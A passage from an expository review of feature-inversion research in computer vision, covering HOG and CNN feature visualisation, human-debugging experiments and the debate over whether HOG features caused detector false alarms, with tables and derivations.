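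The pixel scores also cover a narrow range, from 0.620 to 0.671. Either exemplar LDA or ridge regression has the best pixel score in all 20 categories, and the dictionary never does. Recognition is more relevant than pixel score for somebody who wants to know whether a patch could be mistaken for a car.

### Where the dictionary does worse

The dictionary's lead over direct optimisation in the recognition test is only an average. In nine of the 20 categories, people did better with direct optimisation:

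| Category | Paired dictionary | Direct optimisation | Glyph |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bicycle | 0.307 | 0.362 | 0.405 |
| Bird | 0.372 | 0.378 | 0.193 |
| Car | 0.585 | 0.617 | 0.359 |
| Cat | 0.199 | 0.381 | 0.139 |
| Cow | 0.197 | 0.230 | 0.072 |
| Dog | 0.343 | 0.351 | 0.107 |
| Motorbike | 0.224 | 0.396 | 0.298 |
| Potted plant | 0.091 | 0.203 | 0.080 |
| Sheep | 0.253 | 0.368 | 0.041 |

If the 2,000 windows were spread evenly, each category had about 100, and a score could easily be off by 0.05 through chance alone. Chance could therefore explain the differences for birds, dogs, cars and cows, but it is not a plausible explanation for cats or motorbikes, where direct optimisation did almost twice as well.

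Five of the nine categories are animals, and the horse is the only animal in PASCAL (apart from people) for which the dictionary did better. Vondrick and colleagues point out that direct optimisation recovered the eyes of a sheep and a cat. Viewers may need details of that size to tell one furry animal from another, and the dictionary tends to smooth them away. The dictionary did best on objects with a simple overall shape, such as televisions (0.682), aeroplanes (0.645) and bottles (0.446).

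The plain glyph beat the dictionary on bicycles and motorbikes. Vondrick and colleagues attribute the bicycle result to the unusual circular gradients of bicycles. A ring of strokes is easy to recognise as a wheel even in a diagram, and the same explanation would fit motorbikes.

The dictionary's score of 0.676 for people exaggerates how clearly the inversions show them. Vondrick and colleagues found that viewers were too ready to answer "person", whatever the picture showed, which raises the score for people and lowers the others. The overall results stand, because a viewer who was purely guessing would still average 5% over the 20 categories, however often they answered "person".

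Viewers also confused bottles with people, motorbikes with bicycles, and animals with other animals, much as detectors do. Across categories, their accuracy had a rank correlation of 0.77 with the average precision of a HOG detector, so people mostly did poorly on the same categories as the detector. Lost information in HOG would explain this, but some categories may be difficult regardless of HOG. Chairs, for instance, vary a great deal in shape and would be harder to recognise than televisions with many other features too.

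### Detail that the pictures leave out

The dictionary's pictures lack fine detail, but Vondrick and colleagues showed that HOG records at least some of it. They wrote a program that draws triangles of random size, position, rotation and brightness, and keeps a triangle only if it improves the reconstruction. After running for a few days, the program produced a picture with more fine detail than the dictionary had recovered in seconds.

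A search like this has a much weaker prior than a dictionary of photograph fragments. Some of the sharpness comes from the triangles' own edges, but the correct placement of those edges must have come from the features. The features therefore contained information that the dictionary method did not recover, so a blurry inversion is weak evidence that a detector lacked some detail. Later researchers inverted HOG more exactly, without a search that took days.

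The results also depend on template size, with reasonable inversions for templates of 10 by 10 cells or more and blurry ones at 5 by 5. Vondrick and colleagues say that larger templates are easier to invert because they are less invariant. One cell is a fortieth of the width of a 40 by 40 template but a fifth of the width of a 5 by 5 one, so uncertainty about where an edge lies within its cell affects a much larger share of the smaller template's image.

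They also compared their pictures with the SIFT reconstructions of Weinzaepfel and colleagues, which were sharper, and concluded that HOG is the coarser descriptor. The comparison cannot establish this, because Weinzaepfel and colleagues pasted in pieces of real photographs, which are sharp whatever the descriptor recorded, while the dictionary method averages up to 25 overlapping blocks, which blurs the result. Comparing the descriptors would require inverting both with the same algorithm.

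### Colours that HOG never recorded

HOG stores no colours, but a paired dictionary can produce them if its image atoms come from colour photographs. Vondrick and colleagues trained such a dictionary and found that it often coloured grass and sky correctly but gave indoor scenes and man-made objects arbitrary colours.

MIT's *Does HOG capture color?* tests where the colours come from by turning photographs upside down before computing HOG. Skies that were blue in the upright version often changed colour. The program has no information about where in the photograph a patch lies, so it cannot have learned that the top of a picture is usually blue. It must rely on something in the gradients, perhaps the way a sky gets lighter towards the horizon.

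This is how a person might colour in a black-and-white photograph. The features carry some information about colour, because certain textures tend to go with certain colours, but they do not record the colour of the particular object. A red car and a blue car with the same gradients would come out the same colour. Vondrick and colleagues used greyscale for the rest of their work because they found those pictures more intuitive. Viewers who know that HOG omits colour can tell that the colours are invented, but nothing alerts them when a greyscale dictionary completes half an outline.

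### Comparing versions of a feature

The dictionary method needs only pairs of images and features, so the same program can learn to invert other descriptors. Vondrick and colleagues used the method to look at individual steps of HOG, then applied it to CNN features in 2015.

One photograph shows a man in a dark room, and the inversion of its HOG features reveals the room behind him, including the structure of the wall, a lamp post and a chair. These details appear because normalisation raises the weak gradients in dark areas to normal strength. Vondrick and colleagues found that inversions of HOG without normalisation were less noisy but changed with the lighting. Normalisation can therefore help a detector find a car in the shade, but it also amplifies clutter in the background.

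They also inverted only four of the 31 numbers in each cell, the ones that record the gradient energy around the cell and that glyphs do not display. The resulting picture was degraded but still informative, and showed mostly the sharper edges.

Finally, they trained a dictionary on the histogram of sparse codes (HSC), an alternative to HOG that learns its patterns from natural images and had improved detection in other researchers' tests. The HSC pictures looked similar to the HOG ones but were less noisy. They also often left out timestamps and captions added to photographs, which HOG picked up strongly. Vondrick and colleagues suggest that HSC drops added text because such text is rare in the natural images it learned from. The dictionary trained on HSC also has its own atoms and prior, which could partly explain the missing captions. Here too, people judged the differences by eye.

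### Pictures of what a detector has learned

Because a DPM's templates have the same layout as HOG features, Vondrick and colleagues could also make pictures of the templates. They set the negative weights to zero and inverted the remaining weights as if they were an image's HOG features. They did this for the whole-object and part templates of eleven categories, including cars, people, bottles and horses. A viewer can usually recognise the category from the picture alone, and the pictures show more structure than glyphs of the same templates. The 2012 examples include the tail of an aeroplane, a bus facing right and a person with a tilted head.

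Since there is no source image here, the procedure is closer to activation maximisation than to feature inversion. In fact, a short calculation shows that the positive weights are what activation maximisation would find if it worked on features instead of pixels. HOG features are never negative. For any non-negative feature vector φ of length 1,

w · φ ≤ w⁺ · φ ≤ ‖w⁺‖

where w⁺ is w with its negative entries set to zero. Dropping negative weights can only raise the score, which gives the first inequality, and the second holds for any vector of length 1. Both become equalities when φ points in the same direction as w⁺. So the positive part of a template is the pattern of features that scores highest for its length. Real HOG features must also respect the cap at 0.2 and the overlap between blocks, so no photograph may have exactly these features.

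A picture made this way shows what raises the score but leaves out what lowers it. Suppose a template has weights (2, −3). A window with features (1, 0) scores 2 and a window with features (1, 1) scores −1, so the detector may accept the first and reject the second. Keeping only the positive weights, (2, 0), would give both windows a score of 2. Someone looking at the picture would see that the first feature raises the score, but not that the second can cause a window to be rejected. This is a large omission because the detector's main task is to reject background.

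Another experiment also uses the negative weights. Vondrick and colleagues trained simple linear detectors with a single template, then moved the features of a real object in steps along the detector's weight vector w, inverting the result each time. Adding t times w to the features raises the score by t‖w‖², strengthening features with positive weights and weakening those with negative ones. As the score rose, the important edges became more pronounced, producing what the researchers called "super objects". When they moved the features in the opposite direction, the object dissolved into something like background noise.

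Vondrick and colleagues also inverted points halfway between the features of two objects of the same category, for example two cars seen from different angles. A linear template gives the midpoint the average of the two scores, so if it accepts both cars, it must accept the midpoint too. The picture of the midpoint often didn't look like a car. They concluded that no single linear template can detect cars perfectly, which supported the common practice of training separate templates for different views.

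The practice is sensible, but the argument has a gap. A detector is only applied to features computed from images, and the midpoint between two such features might not correspond to any image. The dictionary still produces a picture for the midpoint because it can produce one for any list of numbers. Showing that a single template must fail would require a real photograph of something else whose features lie at or near the midpoint.

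## Whether HOG features caused the false alarms, 2013–2015

Vondrick and colleagues had seen in the photograph of the dark room that HOG can bring out background clutter people don't notice. To find out how such clutter affects detection, they ran the DPM on the PASCAL VOC 2007 test photographs and used the paired dictionary to invert the features of some of the highest-scoring false alarms.

When inverted, the HOG features of the patch of sea water looked like a car. Vondrick and colleagues also printed inverted detections of people, chairs and cars, all of them false alarms, and asked readers to guess which ones were false. The original photographs, printed on a separate page, include buses that the detector had mistaken for chairs and cherries that it had mistaken for people. MIT News describes another inversion that seems to show a woman sitting at a vanity mirror. The original photograph,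 in which a standard detector reported a person, shows an aeroplane above a forest.

Vondrick and colleagues concluded that the features caused the false alarms. No detector can distinguish windows with identical features, so neither a better learning algorithm nor a larger training set would remove the error. They made this claim about the particular false alarms in their pictures, which they said would "likely persist", and acknowledged that detectors make many other kinds of error. MIT News gave a broader conclusion, that the results suggested the learning algorithms were "just fine" and more data would not help.

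### People in place of the detector

A page of selected pictures cannot support a conclusion about detectors in general. For a larger test, Vondrick and colleagues adapted a method called human debugging, which Parikh and Zitnick describe in *Human-Debugging of Machines*. Researchers replace one component of a computer vision system with people, give them the same information the component would get, and measure how much the whole system improves. If it improves a lot, the component they replaced is a weak one.

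In one experiment, Parikh and Zitnick gave people and standard learning algorithms the same feature vectors and the same classification task. People saw the vectors as abstract patterns, so they could not use their knowledge of the world. Parikh and Zitnick found no evidence that people learned better than the algorithms, and people gained little from extra training examples. The choice of features affected accuracy more than the algorithm or the amount of data did. In another experiment, people took over different stages of a parts-based person detector. The weakest stage was recognising heads, hands and other body parts in small patches.

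Vondrick and colleagues replaced everything that comes after the HOG features with human judges. For each category, they took about 5,000 windows from the DPM's top detections on VOC 2007, of which around 20% were true positives. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk saw the inversion of each window, at the resolution the DPM used, and said whether it showed the object. Twenty-five people judged each window, and its score was the fraction who said yes. The researchers ranked the windows by score and calculated an AP for this "human detector" to compare with the DPM's.

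| Category | People looking at HOG inversions | DPM | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 0.78 | 0.58 | +0.20 |
| Chair | 0.63 | 0.51 | +0.12 |
| Car | 0.83 | 0.87 | −0.04 |
| Person | 0.69 | 0.79 | −0.10 |

When people judged the original colour photographs of the chair windows, their AP rose from 0.63 to 0.96. Vondrick and colleagues took the gap as a measure of the information HOG discards. They considered people and the DPM tied on cars, and suggested that people did badly on the person category because they easily imagine human figures in abstract pictures. They thought HOG could still yield some further performance, but that the DPM was probably "very close to the performance limit of HOG".

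The cat result does not fit that conclusion well, since people beat the DPM by 0.20 with the same features. The scores in the table also cover only the windows that the DPM shortlisted. On the full VOC 2007 test, a DPM's AP is much lower, at about 0.20 for chairs and 0.23 for cats. Because people in the study saw only the shortlist, they could not gain by finding objects that the detector had missed or lose by reporting objects in windows that it had rightly ignored.

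The earlier rank correlation of 0.77 between human and detector accuracy compares whole categories, so it does not show that people and detectors fail on the same windows. A slide about chairs in Vondrick and colleagues' conference talk gives a correlation coefficient of 0.5, apparently between people's scores and the DPM's. This is more relevant, but two rankings that both put real chairs near the top will correlate even if their mistakes are unrelated. The talk did include examples of missed objects and false alarms that people and the DPM shared.

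### Why a high-scoring false alarm looks like the object

The researchers could expect some resemblance between these false alarms and real objects, because they picked windows with high scores. *Deformable Part Models are Convolutional Neural Networks* (Girshick, Iandola and colleagues, 2014) reports that a HOG detector commonly scores about 250,000 windows per photograph. The test set has about 5,000 photographs, so the top false alarms are among the highest-scoring of more than a billion windows.

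The effect of this selection is easy to see for a single template with weights w. Any feature vector φ splits into a part that points along w and a remainder r at right angles to it:

φ = (w · φ / ‖w‖²) w + r

The score w · φ depends only on the first part, so choosing high-scoring windows guarantees that this part is large. This part also looks like the object. In the "super objects" experiment, adding more of w to a feature vector strengthened the object's important edges in the inversion. The inverted false alarms therefore show well why the detector responded. It found car-like edges in the water. Whether the detector also had information that could have led it to reject the window depends on r.

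Suppose two features describe the outline of a car and a third describes ripples. Real cars have the feature values (1, 1, 0), and the patch of water has (1, 1, 1). With weights of (1, 1, 0), both score 2. An inversion of the water's features would show the outline of a car with ripples over it, and most viewers would call it a car. But weights of (1, 1, −1) would give the cars 2 and the water 1, so a better learning algorithm or more pictures of water could remove the error without new features. The features would be the cause only if the water also had the values (1, 1, 0).

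Vondrick and colleagues judged the similarity by eye. They did not report how far the features of the false alarms were from those of the nearest real objects, or whether a detector could learn to reject the false alarms and still find the real cars.

Their own study with people provides part of the missing comparison. People ranked windows by looking at inverted HOG features. All the windows had scored well with the DPM, and about four fifths were false alarms. If those false alarms had looked like real objects, people would have ranked the windows roughly at random, for an AP of about 0.20. Their APs were between 0.63 and 0.83, so they could tell many of the false alarms from real objects. For cats and chairs, they did this better than the DPM. The few highest-scoring false alarms may still be indistinguishable from real objects, but this is unlikely to be true of the DPM's false alarms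 in general.

### A lower bound on what HOG contains

Vondrick and colleagues treated humans as an ideal learning algorithm, and one of their slides describes the chair result as "Poor despite perfect learning". If humans were ideal learners, no HOG detector could beat them, but the DPM did so on cars and people. As in the recognition test, human accuracy is therefore only a lower bound on the accuracy possible with HOG, and the DPM's accuracy is also only a lower bound.

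People saw the paired dictionary's picture of the features, which leaves out details that the slow triangle search recovered. A different picture might have raised their scores, as direct optimisation did for cats in the recognition test. Parikh and Zitnick found a similar effect when they drew the same 32 numbers in four ways. People scored 34% on a task with coloured bars but 50% with a heat map. The gap between 0.63 and 0.96 for chairs therefore reflects information lost by the dictionary as well as by HOG.

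People have also seen many more chairs than any training set contains, but hardly any inverted HOG features. A program trained on HOG vectors could learn regularities that a person looking at the pictures would never notice, which may be why the DPM outperformed people on cars.

The dictionary can also make the opposite error and add structure that looks like an object, because its atoms come from photographs. *Learning visual biases from human imagination* (2014) describes an experiment that depends on this. The researchers drew 150,000 feature vectors from random noise, inverted them with the HOGgles algorithm, and asked people whether each picture showed a particular object. They averaged the vectors that people mistook for the object, averaged those that people recognised as noise, and used the two averages to build a template of what people expect the object to look like.

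Those pictures were made without a photograph or detector, so seeing a car in one does not prove that the features came from anything like a car. But the experiment was designed to use such mistakes, not to measure how often the dictionary misleads people. Unlike the noise, the false alarms had received high scores from the DPM, which did not use the dictionary, and viewers then saw the same category in the inversions. The dictionary alone is unlikely to have produced that agreement, though it may have made the pictures more convincing.

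Vondrick and colleagues did not respond directly to these objections in the 2015 version of their article. They changed "to blame" to "responsible for these failures" and left the argument and the study almost unchanged. Their new method for recovering several images from one feature vector could have shown whether the features of the sea-water patch fit a picture of water as well as one of a car, but they used it on other examples. They added one piece of outside evidence, that recent advances in recognition had come from richer features.

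### Better learning with the same features

Vondrick also co-wrote *Do We Need More Training Data?* (Zhu, Vondrick and colleagues, 2015), which approached the question without inversions. The researchers kept the HOG features fixed and varied the model and the amount of data. They collected 81,075 labelled objects for 11 PASCAL categories, about 13 times as many as in the standard training set, and tested their detectors on photographs from PASCAL 2010. They also ran experiments on faces.

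They started with rigid templates, using several per category to cover different views and giving each window the score of its best template. Accuracy rose at first but levelled off at about 10 templates with 100 examples each. After that it rose so slowly that even motorbikes, the fastest-improving category, would have needed around 10¹² examples to reach an average precision of 95 out of 100. Beyond a certain number, extra background photographs made little difference. These results support Vondrick and colleagues' view that more data alone would not have fixed HOG detectors.

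However, the learning algorithm was not "just fine", because with its usual settings it could produce a worse template when given more training examples. Zhu and colleagues fixed this by retuning the setting that controls how closely the weights fit the training examples for each amount of data.

Another problem appeared when they trained one template on faces seen from all angles and another on only the frontal faces from the same set. On the full training set, the all-angle template made 900 errors and the frontal template made 470, even though the all-angle template scored better on the measure the training algorithm optimises. That algorithm, a support vector machine, penalises a misclassified example more the further it falls on the wrong side of the decision boundary, so a few side views that no single template can handle may distort the weights for all the other faces. Both templates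 used HOG, so the features cannot explain the extra 430 errors.

Changing the model helped even more. The best set of rigid face templates reached an AP of 76 with 900 training faces. A DPM that learned its own parts reached 79. When people marked facial landmarks in the training pictures, a DPM reached 91 with fewer than 200 faces. For buses, models with parts raised the AP from 56 to 63 or 64.

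Zhu and colleagues explain the advantage of parts by showing that a DPM is equivalent to a collection of rigid templates, one for each arrangement of the parts. Their models allowed about 10²⁰ arrangements. The templates share the same few parts, so they can learn from the same examples. The DPM can also score arrangements that never occurred in training. To separate these two benefits, the researchers built a version that could use only arrangements that occurred in training. With marked landmarks, it reached 85 on faces. Sharing parts therefore accounts for 9 of the 15 points between 76 and 91, and new arrangements account for the other 6.

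These results are relevant to the Bayes risk, the lowest error rate that any classifier could achieve with a given set of features. If HOG detectors had already reached it, only new features could reduce errors further. Nobody can calculate the Bayes risk for HOG, but it can be no higher than the error rate of any existing HOG detector. Zhu and colleagues agreed that HOG was limited, but they disputed the idea that researchers should work on better features instead of better learning algorithms, because they had made large improvements without changing the features.

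Their evidence is weaker for the detector that found a car in the sea, which was a DPM and so already had the benefit of parts. The most relevant comparison is between the two kinds of face DPM, where better training reduced the shortfall from a perfect score from 21 points to 9. That improvement required extra annotation, and faces vary less than most PASCAL objects. On the other objects, the researchers' extension of the DPM brought no significant gain. Better learning with HOG was clearly possible, but nobody had yet found a way to improve much on the DPM for cars or chairs.

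### New features and new training data

*Rich feature hierarchies for accurate object detection and semantic segmentation* (Girshick, Donahue and colleagues, 2013) replaced HOG with features from a CNN. Its detector, R-CNN, uses a separate program to propose about 2,000 regions of the image that might contain an object. It stretches each region to 227 by 227 pixels, computes 4,096 features from it with the CNN, and scores them with linear classifiers. On VOC 2007, R-CNN had an mAP of 54.2 out of 100, compared with 33.7 for the DPM.

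Vondrick and colleagues cited this evidence in 2015. But R-CNN changed several things at once, including how it selected candidate regions. The candidate regions are unlikely to explain much of the gain, because an earlier system that used the same ones with SIFT-based features scored 35.1 on VOC 2010, compared with 53.7 for R-CNN.

The difference in training data is harder to discount. The network first learned to classify 1.2 million labelled photographs from a collection called ImageNet. Girshick, Donahue and colleagues then fine-tuned it, or trained it further, on PASCAL pictures. They considered the available detection data too scarce to train such a large network without the ImageNet stage. The ordinary HOG detectors had no equivalent stage.

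Part of R-CNN's gain also came from better learning on top of the features. Two further layers combine the outputs of the network's convolutional layers in a non-linear way. After fine-tuning, the convolutional features alone gave an mAP of 47.3, and adding the two layers raised it to 54.2. The researchers concluded that the convolutional features were already general and that fine-tuning mostly taught the layers above them to classify PASCAL objects.

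Girshick, Iandola and colleagues ran a closer test of the features by putting them into a DPM. They used the output of the fifth convolutional layer of a network trained on ImageNet, without fine-tuning. They then trained a DPM on it with the standard algorithm, using sliding windows instead of region proposals. The table compares the main VOC 2007 results from both articles. (Zhu and colleagues used different test pictures, so their results do not belong in it.)

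| Detector | Features | mAP |
|---|---|---|
| Whole-object templates without parts | HOG | 25.2 |
| DPM with eight parts | HOG | 33.7 |
| DPM with eight parts | Histogram of sparse codes (HSC) | 34.3 |
| DPM with eight parts | CNN, no fine-tuning | 44.4 |
| Whole-object templates without parts | CNN, no fine-tuning, adjusted to tolerate small shifts | 45.2 |
| R-CNN, convolutional layers only | CNN, no fine-tuning | 44.2 |
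| R-CNN, all layers | CNN, fine-tuned | 54.2 |
| R-CNN with box correction | CNN, fine-tuned | 58.5 |
| R-CNN with box correction | Deeper CNN, fine-tuned | 66.0 |

Switching from HOG to CNN features raised the mAP by 10.7 points in detectors with eight parts and by about 20 points in detectors without parts. Adding parts raised the mAP of a HOG detector by 8.5 points but that of a CNN detector by only about one. Girshick, Iandola and colleagues suggest that this is because some of the CNN's features already respond to parts, such as a cat's head.

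Even this comparison involves a difference in training as well as features. For the CNN version, the researchers added badly placed boxes on real objects to the usual background examples. Without these boxes, the best version's mAP fell from 45.2 to 38.8, cutting its lead over the standard HOG DPM from 11.5 points to 5.1. Adding the boxes might have helped HOG too, but the article gives no figure for that. The 38.8 is still well above the 25.2 that HOG achieved without parts, so the new features clearly helped, though how much depends on which detectors are compared.

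The benefit also varied greatly between categories. With the best CNN version, AP rose from 12.7 to 41.0 for dogs, from 21.1 to 47.0 for sheep and from 23.0 to 40.4 for cats, but only from 20.0 to 26.3 for chairs. For cars, the HOG DPM was slightly better, with 58.2 against 56.5. The new features alone therefore did not improve car detection, although the sea-water example had suggested that car detectors needed them. Fine-tuned R-CNN reached 71.0 for cars, but it also had additional layers and used different candidate regions.

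The study with people had suggested that HOG still contained unused information about cats. A better learning algorithm might therefore have achieved some of the improvement on cats with HOG, although the CNN features may also have captured information about fur, faces and colours that HOG lost.

All of these CNN features depend on the ImageNet photographs. HSC does not need a large labelled collection, so comparing it with HOG shows how much better features can help without one. According to Girshick, Donahue and colleagues, HSC improved the mAP by about 4 points over HOG when its developers compared the two within their own version of the DPM. This gain came from the features, but it was much smaller than the gain from a network trained on ImageNet.

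A CNN gets better features by training on more data, so for a CNN the two are only partly alternatives. Zhu and colleagues' results suggest that rigid HOG templates would have gained little from another million pictures. HOG's formula is fixed, so extra examples can change only the weights that the detector applies to the features. Vondrick and colleagues were therefore right that better features would bring large improvements, but the comparison with R-CNN does not show that HOG features made the DPM's particular false alarms unavoidable.

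### How the mix of errors changed

Girshick, Donahue and colleagues also sorted R-CNN's highest-scoring false alarms into four types, using a diagnostic tool that Hoiem and colleagues had developed:

- a badly placed box on an object of the right category (IoU between 0.1 and 0.5), or a duplicate detection
- confusion with a similar category
- confusion with a dissimilar category
- a detection on background.

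Compared with the DPM, R-CNN had a much larger share of badly placed boxes among its errors and a smaller share of confusions with background or other objects. These confusions include the kinds of mistake that Vondrick and colleagues had illustrated, such as mistaking sea water for a car (a background error) or a bus for a chair (a confusion with a dissimilar category). The R-CNN researchers took this shift as a sign that CNN features distinguish objects much better than HOG does.

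Background errors can become a smaller share of false alarms simply because another kind of error becomes more common. The researchers suspected that R-CNN placed boxes badly because the region proposals often fit objects loosely and because ImageNet training had taught the network to recognise an object wherever it appeared in a picture. Adding a step that predicts a corrected box from the features fixed many of these errors and raised the mAP from 54.2 to 58.5. Since R-CNN was so much more accurate overall, its background errors probably became rarer in absolute terms too. Running it on the windows that Vondrick and colleagues had inverted would have been a more direct test, but neither article on CNN features reports one.

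## Inverting the features of convolutional networks, 2013–2016

A person can work out by hand much of what HOG discards from its hand-designed formula. CNN features depend on millions of weights learned from data, and no such calculation shows what they keep. After R-CNN replaced HOG with CNN features in 2013, detectors were much more accurate, but their builders knew less about what the features contained.

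Over the next three years, researchers found several ways to turn CNN features into pictures. They worked mostly with AlexNet, the network in the original R-CNN, and with networks of similar design. Detectors now use other networks, so these results are of historical interest, though researchers still use later versions of the methods.

AlexNet takes a picture of 227 by 227 pixels and passes it through five convolutional layers. Each layer slides small filters over the output of the previous one and sets negative results to zero. After the first, second and fifth layers, max pooling keeps only the largest value in each small neighbourhood. Three fully connected layers follow (fc6, fc7 and fc8), in which every number can depend on the whole picture. fc8 gives a score for each of 1,000 ImageNet categories. R-CNN could use the pooled output of the fifth layer, called pool5, or the output of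 fc6 or fc7.

### Looking at one unit at a time

The earliest pictures showed what activated a single unit, meaning one number in a layer's output. In *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, Zeiler and Fergus (2013) took one strong response, set everything else in its layer to zero and ran the network's steps backwards to the pixels. Max pooling loses the position of the largest value, so their program recorded these positions when running the network forward and reused them when running it backwards.

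Zeiler and Fergus did this for the nine strongest responses of each filter. The second layer responded to corners and coloured edges, the third to textures such as mesh, and the fourth to things like dog faces and birds' legs. The fifth responded to whole objects in varied poses. The nine photographs for one filter seemed to have nothing in common, but the projections showed that it was responding to the grass in the background. The pictures also exposed flaws in AlexNet's first two layers, and Zeiler and Fergus improved its accuracy by using smaller, more closely spaced filters in the first layer.

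These projections look sharp partly because they use the recorded positions, which come from the photograph and not from the layer's output. A sharp outline therefore does not show that the features contain the outline's position. The most active filter also does not always respond to the part of the image that most affects the classification. When Zeiler and Fergus covered parts of a photograph of a car with a grey square, they found that the most active filter in the fifth layer responded to text on the car, but the classifier's output depended most on the wheel.

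Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, used activation maximisation to make a picture of each category. Starting from a blank image I, their program looked for a high value of

S(I) − λ‖I‖²

where S is the network's score for the category and the second term stops the pixel values from growing without limit. They used the raw score because a search can also raise a category's probability by lowering the scores of all the others. The resulting images combine several aspects of the object in one picture. Simonyan and colleagues also showed that Zeiler and Fergus's projections are almost the same as the derivative of a unit with respect to the pixels. A derivative measures how small changes to the photograph would affect the unit, which is different from asking what picture the features could have come from.

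Girshick, Donahue and colleagues visualised R-CNN's features with real photographs. They treated individual pool5 units as if they were detectors, ran each on about 10 million image regions and showed the 16 regions with the highest responses. One unit responded to people, another to text and another to red blobs. One responded to both dog faces and arrays of dots. Because the images are real photographs, no image prior could have distorted them.

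The unit that responds to both dogs and dots does not necessarily cause false alarms, because R-CNN scores a region using thousands of units, and the others may well respond differently to a dog and a pattern of dots. Finding out whether two things produce similar features overall requires inverting all the features together.

### Searching for an image by gradient descent

Mahendran and Vedaldi (2014), in *Understanding Deep Image Representations by Inverting Them*, did this for every layer of AlexNet. Their program starts from random noise and repeatedly adjusts all the pixels to reduce

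‖f(σx) − φ‖² / ‖φ‖² + λ₁ Σ|xᵢ|⁶ + λ₂ V(x)

Here φ is the target feature vector, f computes the features, and σ is a constant that scales x to the range of a normal photograph. The first term is zero when the features match. Some layers produce much larger numbers than others, so without the division by ‖φ‖², each layer would need its own balance between matching the features and fitting the prior.

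The other two terms are the image prior. The sixth power has little effect on ordinary pixels but strongly discourages extreme ones, since a pixel twice as far from the average brightness costs 64 times as much. V(x) is based on total variation, which measures how much neighbouring pixels differ:

V(x) = Σ ( (right neighbour − pixel)² + (lower neighbour − pixel)² )^(β/2)

With β = 1, the penalty for an edge does not depend on how abrupt it is. A rise in brightness from 0 to 1 adds 1 to the penalty whether it happens in a single jump or in four steps of 0.25. With β = 2, the jump still adds 1 but the four steps add only 4 × 0.0625 = 0.25, so minimising the penalty favours gradual changes. Mahendran and Vedaldi found that β = 1 left isolated bright or dark spikes at the points where the network samples the image. They chose β = 2, which removes the spikes but also softens real edges. They noted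 in their 2016 article that with β = 2 the penalty is no longer strictly total variation.

To know how to change the pixels, the program needs the derivative of the whole expression with respect to each of them. It gets this by backpropagation, which works backwards through the layers. People train networks with the same calculation, except that training changes the weights and leaves the images alone. The program also uses momentum, so that each step continues partly in the direction of earlier ones:

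m ← 0.9m − η · gradient, then x ← x + m

where η is the step size. The search takes a few hundred steps.

### Rewriting HOG as a network

To run the same search on HOG, Mahendran and Vedaldi needed its derivatives, so they rewrote HOG as a series of network layers. One set of filters measures how far the gradient at each pixel points in each of 18 directions. A gate then passes the gradient's length to the nearest direction and zero to the rest. The remaining steps use mostly standard network layers. Apart from the four energy numbers per cell, which they left out for simplicity, the result matched the HOG code used in the DPM.

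Vondrick and colleagues had also used direct optimisation to search for an image with matching features, but overall it did no better than the paired dictionary. Mahendran and Vedaldi attributed their own success to exact derivatives and a better prior.

They compared their search with the paired dictionary on 100 ImageNet photographs. They scored each inversion by the distance between its features and the target features, as a percentage of the average distance between the features of two different photographs. An inversion that scored 100% would match the target no better than an unrelated photograph does.

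| Method | Features | Distance from target | Time on a CPU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paired dictionary | HOG | 66% | 2–3 seconds |
| Gradient descent | HOG | 28% | 60 seconds |
| Gradient descent | HOG, sharing each gradient between two directions | 11% | not given |
| Gradient descent | SIFT on a regular grid | 11% | not given |

The 2016 article gives a smaller gap, 60.1% against 36.6%, with the error measured relative to the size of the target feature.

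Vondrick and colleagues had not measured how far their pictures' features were from the target features. For the dictionary's pictures, this distance is typically about two thirds of that for an unrelated photograph, so the car-like picture may have quite different features from the patch of sea water it is meant to represent. This weakens the argument they based on their pictures.

Some of this distance may be harmless, because HOG's normalisation amplifies faint texture in flat areas. A slightly too smooth sky could add a lot to the distance without misleading anybody. The test also used whole photographs rather than detection windows. Still, Vondrick and colleagues did not report the distance for the sea-water patch, which would have been easy to measure.

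The drop from 28% to 11% may mean that the modified features hold more information, or just that they are easier to search. In ordinary HOG, turning an edge by a small amount changes nothing until its direction crosses into the next bin, so the derivative doesn't show which way to turn it. Sharing each gradient between two directions fixes this.

Mahendran and Vedaldi also criticised the way Vondrick and colleagues had pictured DPM templates, which was to drop a template's negative weights and invert the rest. They pointed out that usually no image has the features that remain. They instead used activation maximisation on the template's full score, so negative weights counted too. Their pictures show finer detail, for example in a bicycle wheel and the top of a bottle. The pictures from Vondrick and colleagues' dictionary have stronger and straighter edges, for example along the roof of a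 car. Mahendran and Vedaldi suggest that these edges may come from the photographs used to build the dictionary, which is the same one that produced the car in the sea.

### What survives in each layer of AlexNet

The errors in matching AlexNet's features were similar to or lower than those for HOG, even though AlexNet is much deeper. The original photograph consists of 154,587 numbers.

| Layer | Numbers in its output | Distance from target | What the inversions show |
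|---|---|---|---|
| First convolutional layer | 290,400 | 10% | Almost an exact copy |
| Third convolutional layer | 64,896 | 14% | The same photograph, a little fuzzy |
| pool5 | 9,216 | 19% | The same photograph, much fuzzier |
| fc6 | 4,096 | 19% | Similar parts, but not the same ones |
| fc8 | 1,000 | 8.5% | Some recognisable parts, often repeated in different places and sizes |

The last row has the smallest error, but its pictures look least like the original. An image has to satisfy only 1,000 conditions to match fc8, and many different images can do that. A small feature error therefore shows that the search found an image with closely matching features, even if those features contain little of the photograph.

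To see which details of an image the features do not determine, Mahendran and Vedaldi ran the search several times, starting from different random noise each time. When they inverted the deepest layers for an image of a flamingo, the results showed several flamingos or parts of flamingos. In 2016, they repeated the test on a deeper network, VGG-VD-16. For an abstract painting, the texture stayed the same but the corners, edges and patches of colour were in completely different places. A monkey's eye was about 20% larger in the inversion than in the photograph.

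Tatu and colleagues had asked whether all images with the same HOG features look alike. These results show that for the deep layers of AlexNet, images with the same features can look different. Some are scrambled versions of the object. Others hardly resemble natural images. Mahendran and Vedaldi produced images of this second kind when they weakened the prior, and these matched the features even better. The prior therefore determines which kind of image the inversion produces.

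They chose a stronger prior for deeper layers, partly by eye, and later tested the choice by showing 13 people pairs of inversions. For very deep layers, participants found the inversions made with a strong prior much easier to understand, though these were not necessarily more faithful. They also checked whether AlexNet put an inversion in the same category as the original photograph. With a suitable prior, it did so more than 80% of the time in most cases, even for pictures that looked odd. This is a useful test of whether a 20% error matters, but it covers only the category. A detector also has to report a box, and it could get the category right but the box wrong for a picture with three partial flamingos.

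The later layers lose information about position, which is consistent with R-CNN's tendency to place boxes badly. The box correction that fixed many of these errors used features from pool5, where the inversions still show the object in the right place.

### Training a network to invert another

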